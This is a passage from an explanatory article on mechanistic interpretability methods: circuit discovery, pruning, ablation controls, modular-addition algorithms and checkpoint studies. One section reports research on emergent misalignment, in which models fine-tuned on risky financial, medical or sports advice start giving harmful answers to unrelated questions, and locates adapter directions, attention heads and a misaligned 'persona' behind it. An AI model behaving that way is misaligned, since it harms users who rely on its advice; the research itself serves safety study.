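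The direct path from tokens to output scores has 16.8 million virtual weights, but only about 2.1 million parameters determine them, so training can't set them all independently. Training that improves one virtual weight shifts others. Some end up as interference weights, which are useless or harmful side effects of sharing the residual stream.

Turner, Wu and Batson give the example of "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths lower the score of "utions" enough that the model doesn't predict it here. "E" isn't the top token on any of the three main paths, but it scores fairly high on all of them, so it has the highest total.

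### More useful weights than parameters

To find interference weights, the researchers gave each virtual weight a score for effectiveness, which estimates how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a weight *w* that leads directly to the score of token *j*, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activity of the source, p_j is the probability that the model gives to token *j*, and E is the average over the text. Suppose the source is active with s = 1. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of 0.026, about 13,000 times as much.

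A second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss from removing the weight. Harmful weights have negative scores because the loss falls without them. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The weight from "IN" to "E" is the second most effective, after the one to "T".

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to whether it helped. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights in every family were helpful, but at moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

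Even so, a very large number of useful weights remained. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation to measure, so Turner, Wu and Batson estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% of them lowered the loss. Many lowered it by only a tiny amount, but preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would still take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. Preserving 99% would take about 45 million.

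Small size alone therefore doesn't remove entanglement. Transcoder errors can't be the only cause, because interference also appears in the direct path from tokens to output scores, which doesn't use the transcoder.

The number of useful weights depends on the choice of units. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that other units, such as groups of tokens from the same language or part of speech, would give a much sparser description. The model's loss was also still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. A tiny model is clearly easier to test. The researchers could score all 331 million virtual weights for effectiveness on 537 million tokens of text, which would be impractical in a large model.

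### A fine-tuning change of rank one

If fine-tuning created the target behaviour, a researcher can study only the change that it made to the weights. A low-rank adapter keeps this change small. At rank one, the change to a weight matrix is

ΔW = b aᵀ

where *a* and *b* are vectors. For an input x, the adapter computes the single number a · x and adds that multiple of *b* to the output.

In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used rank-one adapters to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice. A single rank-one adapter was enough to produce the effect. It also gave them one direction to track during training, and they reported that this direction turned sharply around the time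 the model became misaligned.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 6,000 pairs of risky and safe financial answers. They trained one version with a single rank-one adapter and another with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. At regular intervals, they asked each version eight harmless questions, 50 times per question, and had another language model judge the answers. Both versions became misaligned.

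They couldn't reproduce the link between a sharp turn and a change in misalignment. To detect turns, they compared the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps before and after. The rank-one adapter turned sharply at around step 200, but misalignment didn't change at that point, and the adapter turned many times later in training. However, the misalignment scores they cite for this comparison come from the rank-32 version, so the test is weaker than one on a single model.

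Rao and colleagues also found a confounder in the training data. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the model's misalignment and protect it against further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. An adapter can learn any consistent difference in its training data, so even a low-rank adapter may contain more than the target behaviour.

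In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce the misalignment. They trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with rank-32 adapters, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original. They ranked the heads by how far this moved the original's activations in the direction that separated harmful from acceptable answers. Of 368 candidate heads, three were in the top five for all three models.

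Next, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the share of harmful answers, with random heads from the same layers as a control.

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

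The answers remained coherent, so the fall wasn't due to general damage. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and the result for the medical model is much less certain than the other two. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another restored 59% to 119% of their usual effect on the preference for harmful answers.

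This experiment shows that researchers studying a fine-tuning change don't have to choose an arbitrary value for ablation, because the original model supplies the output each head would have had without the new behaviour.

But a small change can trigger a large mechanism that was already there. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that features representing a misaligned "persona" control the behaviour in several models. Studying the adapter may therefore show how the model switches into that persona, but not how it composes a harmful answer. Neither 2026 study tested full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, so they don't show whether it would alter the same components.

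### Checkpoints as a dial

Many developers save checkpoints of a model during training, which gives researchers a family of models without extra training. Checkpoints saved close together have similar weights, and nobody designed them around the target behaviour, so they meet two of the conditions in Vaintrob's recipe.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in 154 checkpoints of each of several Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year, choosing a pronoun and making a verb agree with its subject. At each checkpoint they took the smallest circuit they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

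Abilities appeared after about the same number of tokens in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Name mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models got better at identifying indirect objects or just before. A researcher studying the indirect object circuit could therefore start near 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, around step 4,000 of 143,000, before the model has learned most of what it will eventually know.

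Individual heads can change function after that point. Tigges and colleagues found that heads with a clear function sometimes performed it more weakly later, or stopped altogether, while the model's accuracy held steady. In the task of identifying indirect objects, other heads took over and the algorithm stayed the same. An explanation from an early checkpoint may therefore still describe the algorithm in the finished model, even if its list of heads is out of date.

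### A dial for memorisation

Researchers can also train a family of models that differ in one chosen setting. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied how strongly training encourages memorisation by mixing two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · standard loss + α · sharpened loss

The sharpened loss divides all the logits by 0.1, making the gaps between them ten times as large, and then converts them into probabilities. At α = 0, training is ordinary.

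The researchers trained six kinds of model, from 82 million to 27 billion parameters, at six values of α. For each of five benchmarks, they added 50 questions with their answers to the training text and held back 950 others. Accuracy on the added questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the held-back questions hardly changed. The largest model responded to α about twice as strongly as the smallest.

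Zhang and Emami attribute this to a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which confident predictions receive stronger updates. Their formula suggests a different explanation. With only two possible tokens, if the right one leads by one logit, the gradient pushing its logit up is 0.27 under the standard loss and 0.0005 under the sharpened loss. If it trails by one logit, the gradients are 0.73 and 10. The sharpened loss therefore concentrates on training tokens that the model still gets wrong, which would include exceptions to a general rule.

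Varying α is more useful for identifying confounders than for removing them, because even the lowest value leaves all the memorisation that ordinary training produces. If a component becomes more important to a task as α rises, it may be contributing memorised answers, while a component of the general mechanism should change less. Zhang and Emami's accuracy and loss figures can't show this, so testing it would take a new experiment with ablations at each value of α. The comparison would also be harder than with checkpoints, because each value needs its own training run, and the same mechanism may form in different places in separate runs.

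### The Clock and the Pizza

Separately trained models may not even use the same mechanism. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that small transformers learned to do addition modulo 59. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. This requires multiplying their coordinates, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 4, 2 + 3 and 12 + 5 all equal 5, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, which it can do with absolute values that are easy for an MLP to compute.

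The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formulas for the score of a candidate answer *c* show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero when a and b are exactly opposite each other on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. A Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when the researchers kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

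The choice of algorithm depended on settings that had no effect on final accuracy. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate, which runs from 0 for fixed, uniform attention to 1 for ordinary attention. Networks with a low rate mostly learned the Pizza algorithm and those with a high rate mostly learned the Clock, with a sharp switch between them. The switch came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Two networks that differ only in width can therefore both be perfectly accurate yet use different algorithms, which is a serious problem for anyone who trains a narrower model as a substitute for a wide one.

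Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied that the Clock and the Pizza are two forms of one algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

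This method is exact for 91 because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the network uses an approximate version. Each neuron follows a wave of a certain frequency and responds to a group of answers that are close together on that wave's circle. The right answer is the one shared by groups from several frequencies.

A network needs few frequencies to do modular addition. McCracken and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound on the number needed when frequencies are chosen at random. For addition modulo 59, five frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by a tenth of its own score. For a modulus a hundred times as large, nine are enough. The number of frequencies also grew logarithmically in practice, and *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports nearly identical growth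 for the Clock and Pizza designs.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock circuit doesn't arise naturally at all. They downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and examined the inputs to groups of neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle, as in the Pizza algorithm. They also measured 703 newly trained networks and found almost no difference between the two designs.

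The networks' outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies for reasons other than the gap between the two input numbers. The value was 0.85 for their Clock network and 0.17 for their Pizza network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values of 0.976 to 0.990 in all its networks, under every learning rule it tested. That is strong evidence against the Pizza formula, but it doesn't prove that these networks use the Clock. Zhong and colleagues also found very high values in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that such networks keep a separate circle for each number.

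The two sides are partly describing different levels of detail. The abstract algorithm explains why all these networks use a handful of waves, but it doesn't predict which sums will fail when a researcher removes some of the circles. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain gaps between the inputs, while the Clock network's errors didn't depend on the gap. Anyone who claims that a mechanism carries over from one model to another should therefore say whether they mean the general algorithm, the intermediate representations or the individual components.

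### Does the mechanism carry over to larger models?

For simple language tasks, the general algorithm found in a small model often carries over to larger ones. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of very different sizes identified indirect objects with similar algorithms and similar types of attention heads. All but the 70-million-parameter model also reached about the same final performance on the four tasks they studied, so the 160-million-parameter model would be a reasonable small substitute.

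The details carried over less well. Larger models had larger circuits. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that has already appeared, helped performance in the Pythia models but hurt it in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues' experiments with disabled retrieval heads suggest that backups also differ between models.

The Pythia models also share their design and training data, which probably makes them more alike than models from different developers. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could do, so they couldn't have found mechanisms that appear only at larger scale. They didn't search for circuits in the two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, because it would have taken too much computation.

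A larger model can solve a problem differently from small models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", which is addition modulo 12. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 into February. It doesn't calculate the answer on a circle, as the Clock and Pizza networks do, even though it represents months in a circle.

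The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's activations between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from the question about August into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copies from month questions into addition problems produced the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Even when the model had named the wrong month, copying revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

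The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in one layer, did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Like the small networks, they added using waves, but their algorithm was different, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year.

Size may not explain the difference between Llama and the small networks. The Llama model that Feucht and colleagues studied had learned ordinary addition from general text and could reuse it for calendar months, while the small networks were trained only on modular sums. A small language model trained on general text would be a closer substitute for Llama than a network trained only on the target task, but it would also bring back many of the confounders that the narrow training excluded.

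## Testing whether the circuit belongs to the original model

A circuit found in a reduced model explains the intact model only if the circuit works the way the reduced model does and the reduced model works the way the intact model does. Either condition can fail on its own. A search can find a misleading circuit in a reduced model that works like the intact one. A correct account of a reduced model can also be wrong about the intact one. For example, the name mover heads in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's pruned GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name, so a correct account of the pruned model would be wrong about the intact model.

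### Small circuits that misdescribe their model

Drori's 2026 replication of weight-sparse circuits concerns the step from circuit to reduced model. Drori used Gao and colleagues' pruning method and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones.

The circuits also looked interpretable. In the simplified indirect object task, the model receives a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and should continue with "him", since the pronoun refers to the first name. One attention head in the circuit attends mainly to the start of the sentence and picks up the gender of the name there. One of its output channels then lowers the score of "him" if that name is female.

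Drori tested whether pruning could find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have by altering a task in which the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. In the altered version, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the training text would teach this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer a probability of over 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The threefold difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit.

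On the real pronoun task, a head in the full sparse model attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. One circuit for this task contained none of the nodes that produce this pattern, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the only values the head could copy were large for names and close to zero for everything else. Anyone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend more to the name than to other words.

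Some nodes also changed their roles. In the circuit for indirect objects, one attention output was positive at the end of the sentence if the first name was female and negative if it was male. In the full model, its value there didn't depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. In a milder case, a node responded negatively to female names in the circuit and positively to male names in the full model. It could help separate the genders either way, but a description based on the circuit would be wrong about which inputs it responds to in the full model.

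The last test used new prompts. All the prompts Drori used for pruning on the indirect object task had two names of opposite gender, so two rules fit them equally well: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. If both names have the same gender, the second rule always gives the wrong answer. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81, counting only "him" and "her", so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule.

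Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. These circuits followed the rule that the original model doesn't, and the random seed determined which rule a run found. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably prevent this mistake, but a researcher would have to think of the second rule first to know to add them.

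Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but leaves open whether training sparse models is a good idea. The results don't directly apply to the circuits Gao and colleagues published, because those came from mean ablation. Drori switched to zero ablation because it nearly always gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Nobody yet knows whether sparse models would keep their advantage under a search that rewarded faithfulness as well as small size.

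It isn't obvious how to measure faithfulness for such a search. Drori ranked the full model's nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was ablated, then checked how many of the top 20 were in each circuit. Every circuit scored badly, but many of the missing nodes were active on almost all text and may only have kept later activations in their usual range.

### The normalisation loophole

Part of the problem may come from normalisation, a step in most transformers that divides the residual stream by its overall size before a component reads it. Suppose that 100 nodes each add 0.1 to the stream in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and that the whole stream has a size of 20. After normalisation, the signal is 10/20 = 0.5. Now suppose that a circuit keeps only five of those nodes, and that removing everything else shrinks the stream to a size of 1. The signal is still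 0.5/1 = 0.5, so five per cent of the nodes appear to produce all of it.

Drori confirmed that pruning shrinks the stream before the final normalisation step. To stop the smaller divisors from amplifying the remaining signal, Drori recorded the full model's divisors on each batch of text and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the five nodes would then produce a signal of only 0.5/20 = 0.025. With this change, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same task loss.

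The effect on faithfulness was mixed. With the full model's divisors, circuits from the larger sparse model did better on same-gender prompts, but circuits from the smaller one did worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. Using the full model's divisors is still sensible because it removes one known way to cheat, but it doesn't ensure that a circuit is faithful.

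### Accurate circuits in untrained networks

Searching for a circuit is a kind of training, because choosing which weights to keep can create an ability even when the weights themselves stay fixed. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, showed this with image classifiers whose weights were random and never trained. They trained only a mask, which keeps each weight or sets it to zero. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%, the masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy, against 97.7% for an ordinary trained network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they reached up to 65.4%.

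Scaling up the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones raised the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network further, from 65.3% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% of a trained version. Normalisation can give a pruned language model a similar boost automatically.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Inside a large random network, they found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, with fewer weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found a similar result for translation by applying a different mask for each layer to a single set of random weights. With word representations taken from a trained model, the resulting network scored 92% to 98% as high as fully trained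 transformers on a standard translation metric.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. A network with only 40 connections has 2^40 subnetworks, or about a trillion. If one in a billion happens to do the task well, the network contains about a thousand good ones, and a search guided by gradients can find them without testing every subnetwork. Drori's search chose among nodes rather than single weights, but the number of possible choices is still enormous. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are about 10^33 ways to choose 10 of them and about 10^87 ways to choose 30.

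A circuit found in a trained model isn't necessarily an accident of the search. The masks of Zhou and colleagues kept between 11% and 93% of the weights, far more than a typical circuit for one behaviour, and a search for a very small circuit has fewer options. But accuracy alone can't show that training produced the mechanism. A researcher also needs to know how small and accurate a circuit the same search can find in a model that lacks the mechanism.

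Methods other than pruning have this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper lists similar failures in AI research, where several kinds of methods, including circuit discovery, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

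### Ablated parts that cancel out

A circuit search affects the output through what it removes as well as what it keeps. Suppose a model gives the right answer a lead of 1 point. Node X contributes +4 to that lead, node Y −4, and the rest of the model +1. Ablating X and Y together leaves the lead at 1, so a search will drop both as irrelevant. But the model's answer depends heavily on both nodes, since ablating X alone changes the lead to −3 and ablating Y alone raises it to 5.

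One of the developers of parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into simple pieces, commented on Drori's post that they had seen similar results in their own work. Their explanation was that, in a large model, a search can nearly always find important nodes whose removals cancel in a way that produces the wanted output. The pruned model could then solve even a nonsense task because of which nodes were removed.

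The suggested remedy is to ablate different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once. If those nodes don't matter, removing any combination of them, or partly weakening them, should not change the answer. When each outside node has a 50% chance of removal, half of the trials will remove just one of X and Y and expose the problem.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this test into the training of a decomposition. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, each a matrix of rank one. For every token, a separate network gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The researchers may then multiply the piece by any number *m* with

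g ≤ m ≤ 1

and the model's predictions should hardly change. A piece with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength. Since nobody can try every combination, training uses two kinds of sample. Some values of *m* are random, and others come from an adversary that uses gradients to find the combination that does the most damage.

Removing all the unimportant pieces together is too weak a test, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with a sham decomposition. It has one piece for every passage in the training text, which reproduces the model's output on that passage and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Removing all the unimportant pieces leaves perfect predictions, but the pieces are just a lookup table. Testing many combinations exposes the sham, because leaving some of the other pieces switched on would ruin the predictions. In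 a decomposition that passes this stricter test, the pieces needed for one passage don't interfere with those needed for another, so a researcher can combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of a whole behaviour.

The model needed an average of 205 pieces for each token. Its loss was 2.71 when intact and 2.84 when the strengths were random within the permitted range. The adversary, which searched for a harmful combination, did far more damage. The predictions diverged from the intact model's by 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so some sets of supposedly unimportant pieces completely change the output.

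Some of this damage may come from an adversary adding up the small interference that each unused piece causes, rather than from a real fault in the decomposition. If removing each of 1,000 pieces shifts a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down, removing a random selection typically shifts it by about 0.16. Removing only the 500 that push the same way shifts it by 5. A strong enough adversary could therefore make a faithful circuit fail the test. Making the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of text stops it from exploiting the noise in each input separately, but Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness to demand. They suggest testing the combinations of ablations that a researcher might realistically use. For a single circuit, random ablation is the safer default, though it can miss a rare combination that matters.

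### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when a circuit passes these tests, other circuits may explain the behavior equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to tell whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits did the task perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations as a series of logical operations. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't narrow these to a single explanation.

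Further experiments give some support to capacity reduction. The median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks at once, which leaves less spare capacity, reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. However, no network had only one valid explanation.

Language models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify indirect objects, with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points produced circuits averaging 987 connections, but only 20 connections appeared in all of them.

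They conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. But the search trained a switch for every connection and set whatever it removed to zero. Much the same combination let Drori's search solve a nonsense task, so the search may have created some of the circuits.

In another experiment, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.34 when Edge Pruning had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, but 0.064 when it only had to get the right name. Matching every probability may make the search less likely to produce a circuit that the original model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the extra agreement to connections that predict other tokens and have little to do with the task.

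They also found three connections that could identify indirect objects by themselves with 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The connections run in sequence from the input to the output. If the full model used them only as a chain, removing one should do as much harm as removing two, so it must use them in a more complicated way.

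*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides evidence that different circuits can describe the same computation. It extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying sequences, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The tests also detected a real difference in small models trained to follow two different rules, where direct ablations had already shown that each rule used different components.

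So a low overlap between two lists of connections doesn't prove there are two mechanisms. Researchers also have to compare how the circuits behave on new prompts and what their intermediate values represent. The comparison should keep only the connections the search selected. In the copying experiment, keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. A shared core is less likely to explain the results of Chen and colleagues, whose 20 circuits had almost nothing in common.

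### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation can also make an important part look unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, other heads made up for most of the lost performance. This is called self-repair, and researchers often picture the compensating parts as spares that switch on after damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these parts were active all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Other neurons pushed the answer the opposite way, in proportion to the core's signal. Ablating the core also removes the signal that drives this opposition, so the answer is impaired less than expected even though no new parts have become active.

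They describe the contribution of such a neuron to the right answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the core's signal. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. The term "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. A counterweight has a negative γ. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the neuron normally contributes −2, but it contributes +1 once the signal is gone.

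Ahmad and colleagues fitted this line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each neuron's range. Of the 81 units they tested, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those were counterweights. They chose units that directly affect words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere in the model. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Much of the compensation Gupta and colleagues found in a small Pythia model was of the same kind.

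The formula also shows that common ablation methods remove different amounts of signal. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart, with a neutral value of 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement reverses its signal and takes it past the value for "false", to λ = −2. On the false statement, the same ablation doubles the normal signal. Testing several strengths, including the neutral one, is therefore more informative than a single ablation.

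A behaviour can survive the loss of its circuit even without self-repair. In the sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, small circuits could reproduce some predictions almost exactly, yet removing them left much of the predicted word's probability intact, evidently because other neurons supported the same word. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect, which gives a baseline for judging the effect of removing a circuit.

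### From the reduced model to the intact one

All of these tests can be run on the reduced model alone, so a circuit that passes them may still describe only that model. *Circuit Condensation* therefore compared its circuits with the unmodified model's components and errors. Friedman and colleagues showed that a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs yet differ from it on new ones.

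Reduction may also change the size of a circuit without making the computation simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned image classifiers and looked for the circuit that recognises each class of image. Circuits had about 3 times fewer weights than the dense model's when 70% of the model's weights were removed, and about 9 times fewer when 90% were removed. But they didn't make up a smaller share of the pruned model, and they had slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits at the same fidelity. Fine-tuning without pruning also enlarged the circuits slightly, so a researcher who prunes and retrains a model should compare it with one that was only retrained.

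### Controls, in order

The first three controls test the search, the next three test the circuit it found, and the last tests whether the result depends on the reduction method. A failure early in the list makes the later results hard to interpret.

1. **Run the search on a nonsense task.** Use the same prompts and the same target loss, but assign answers that the model has no reason to give. If the search fails or needs a much larger circuit, the small size of the real circuit is evidence of a real mechanism. If the nonsense circuit is about as small, the real circuit's size and accuracy mean little. Several nonsense tasks are better than one, since some may be unusually easy or hard.

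2. **Search an untrained network of the same design.** A pass means that the search finds nothing comparable, so training must have supplied something that the circuit uses. A failure means that the search can build the behaviour out of random parts. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used this control in a search for interpretable features. It could detect none of 175 features in untrained versions of two language models and 11 of 175 in a third. Passing is a fairly low bar, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only part of the network or using a partly trained checkpoint.

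3. **Repeat the search with new seeds and new samples of prompts.** Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled their data 100 times and found that small changes could produce very different circuits. They recommend reporting this variation routinely. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) is an example of a pass: circuits from three seeds and different sets of prompts had overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. Agreement shows that the result is stable, though a biased search can make the same mistake every time. If the circuits differ, no single one deserves the title of "the" circuit until the researcher has checked whether they behave alike.

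4. **Test the circuit on shifted prompts.** These should separate rules that the original prompts couldn't, as same-gender names did for Drori. In a pass, the circuit succeeds and fails where the full model does. A failure may mean that the search found the wrong rule, or that the model uses several circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. Simply mixing the prompts together can hide this. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit extracted from an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, while a circuit extracted from either task alone was not.

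5. **Compare activations with the intact model.** Record what each node responds to in the circuit, in the full reduced model and, if it has a counterpart there, in the intact model. A pass means that it responds to the same inputs in all three, even if the sizes differ. If its role changes between the circuit and the reduced model, the search is at fault. If it changes between the reduced and intact models, the reduction is.

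6. **Ablate random combinations of nodes outside the circuit.** Include partial ablations, and use the full model's normalisation divisors in at least one version of the test. If the behaviour holds steady, the outside nodes probably don't matter to it. If it varies widely, the circuit has left out something important or depends on removals that cancel. A researcher should also remove the circuit itself and compare the damage with that from removing equally many random nodes, bearing in mind that self-repair can hide part of the loss.

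7. **Reduce the model with a second complexity dial.** If tempering and pruning, for example, both leave a circuit that carries out the same steps, neither method is likely to have created it. If the steps differ, at least one method has changed or removed part of the mechanism, and the researcher has to test each version by intervening on the intact model. Two methods that both retrain the weights could lead to the same new solution, so at least one of the dials should involve no retraining.

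## When to keep the model intact

Several of these controls are needed only because the researcher has changed the model. A researcher who finds a circuit in the intact model doesn't need to compare two models or worry that retraining created the mechanism. Researchers accepted the extra work because of entanglement, but in late 2026 several argued that ordinary models are far less entangled than most of the field had assumed.

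### The argument that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the boldest case for keeping the model intact in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which presents its thesis as a working hypothesis. A neuron in a modern language model adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations have opposite effects. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

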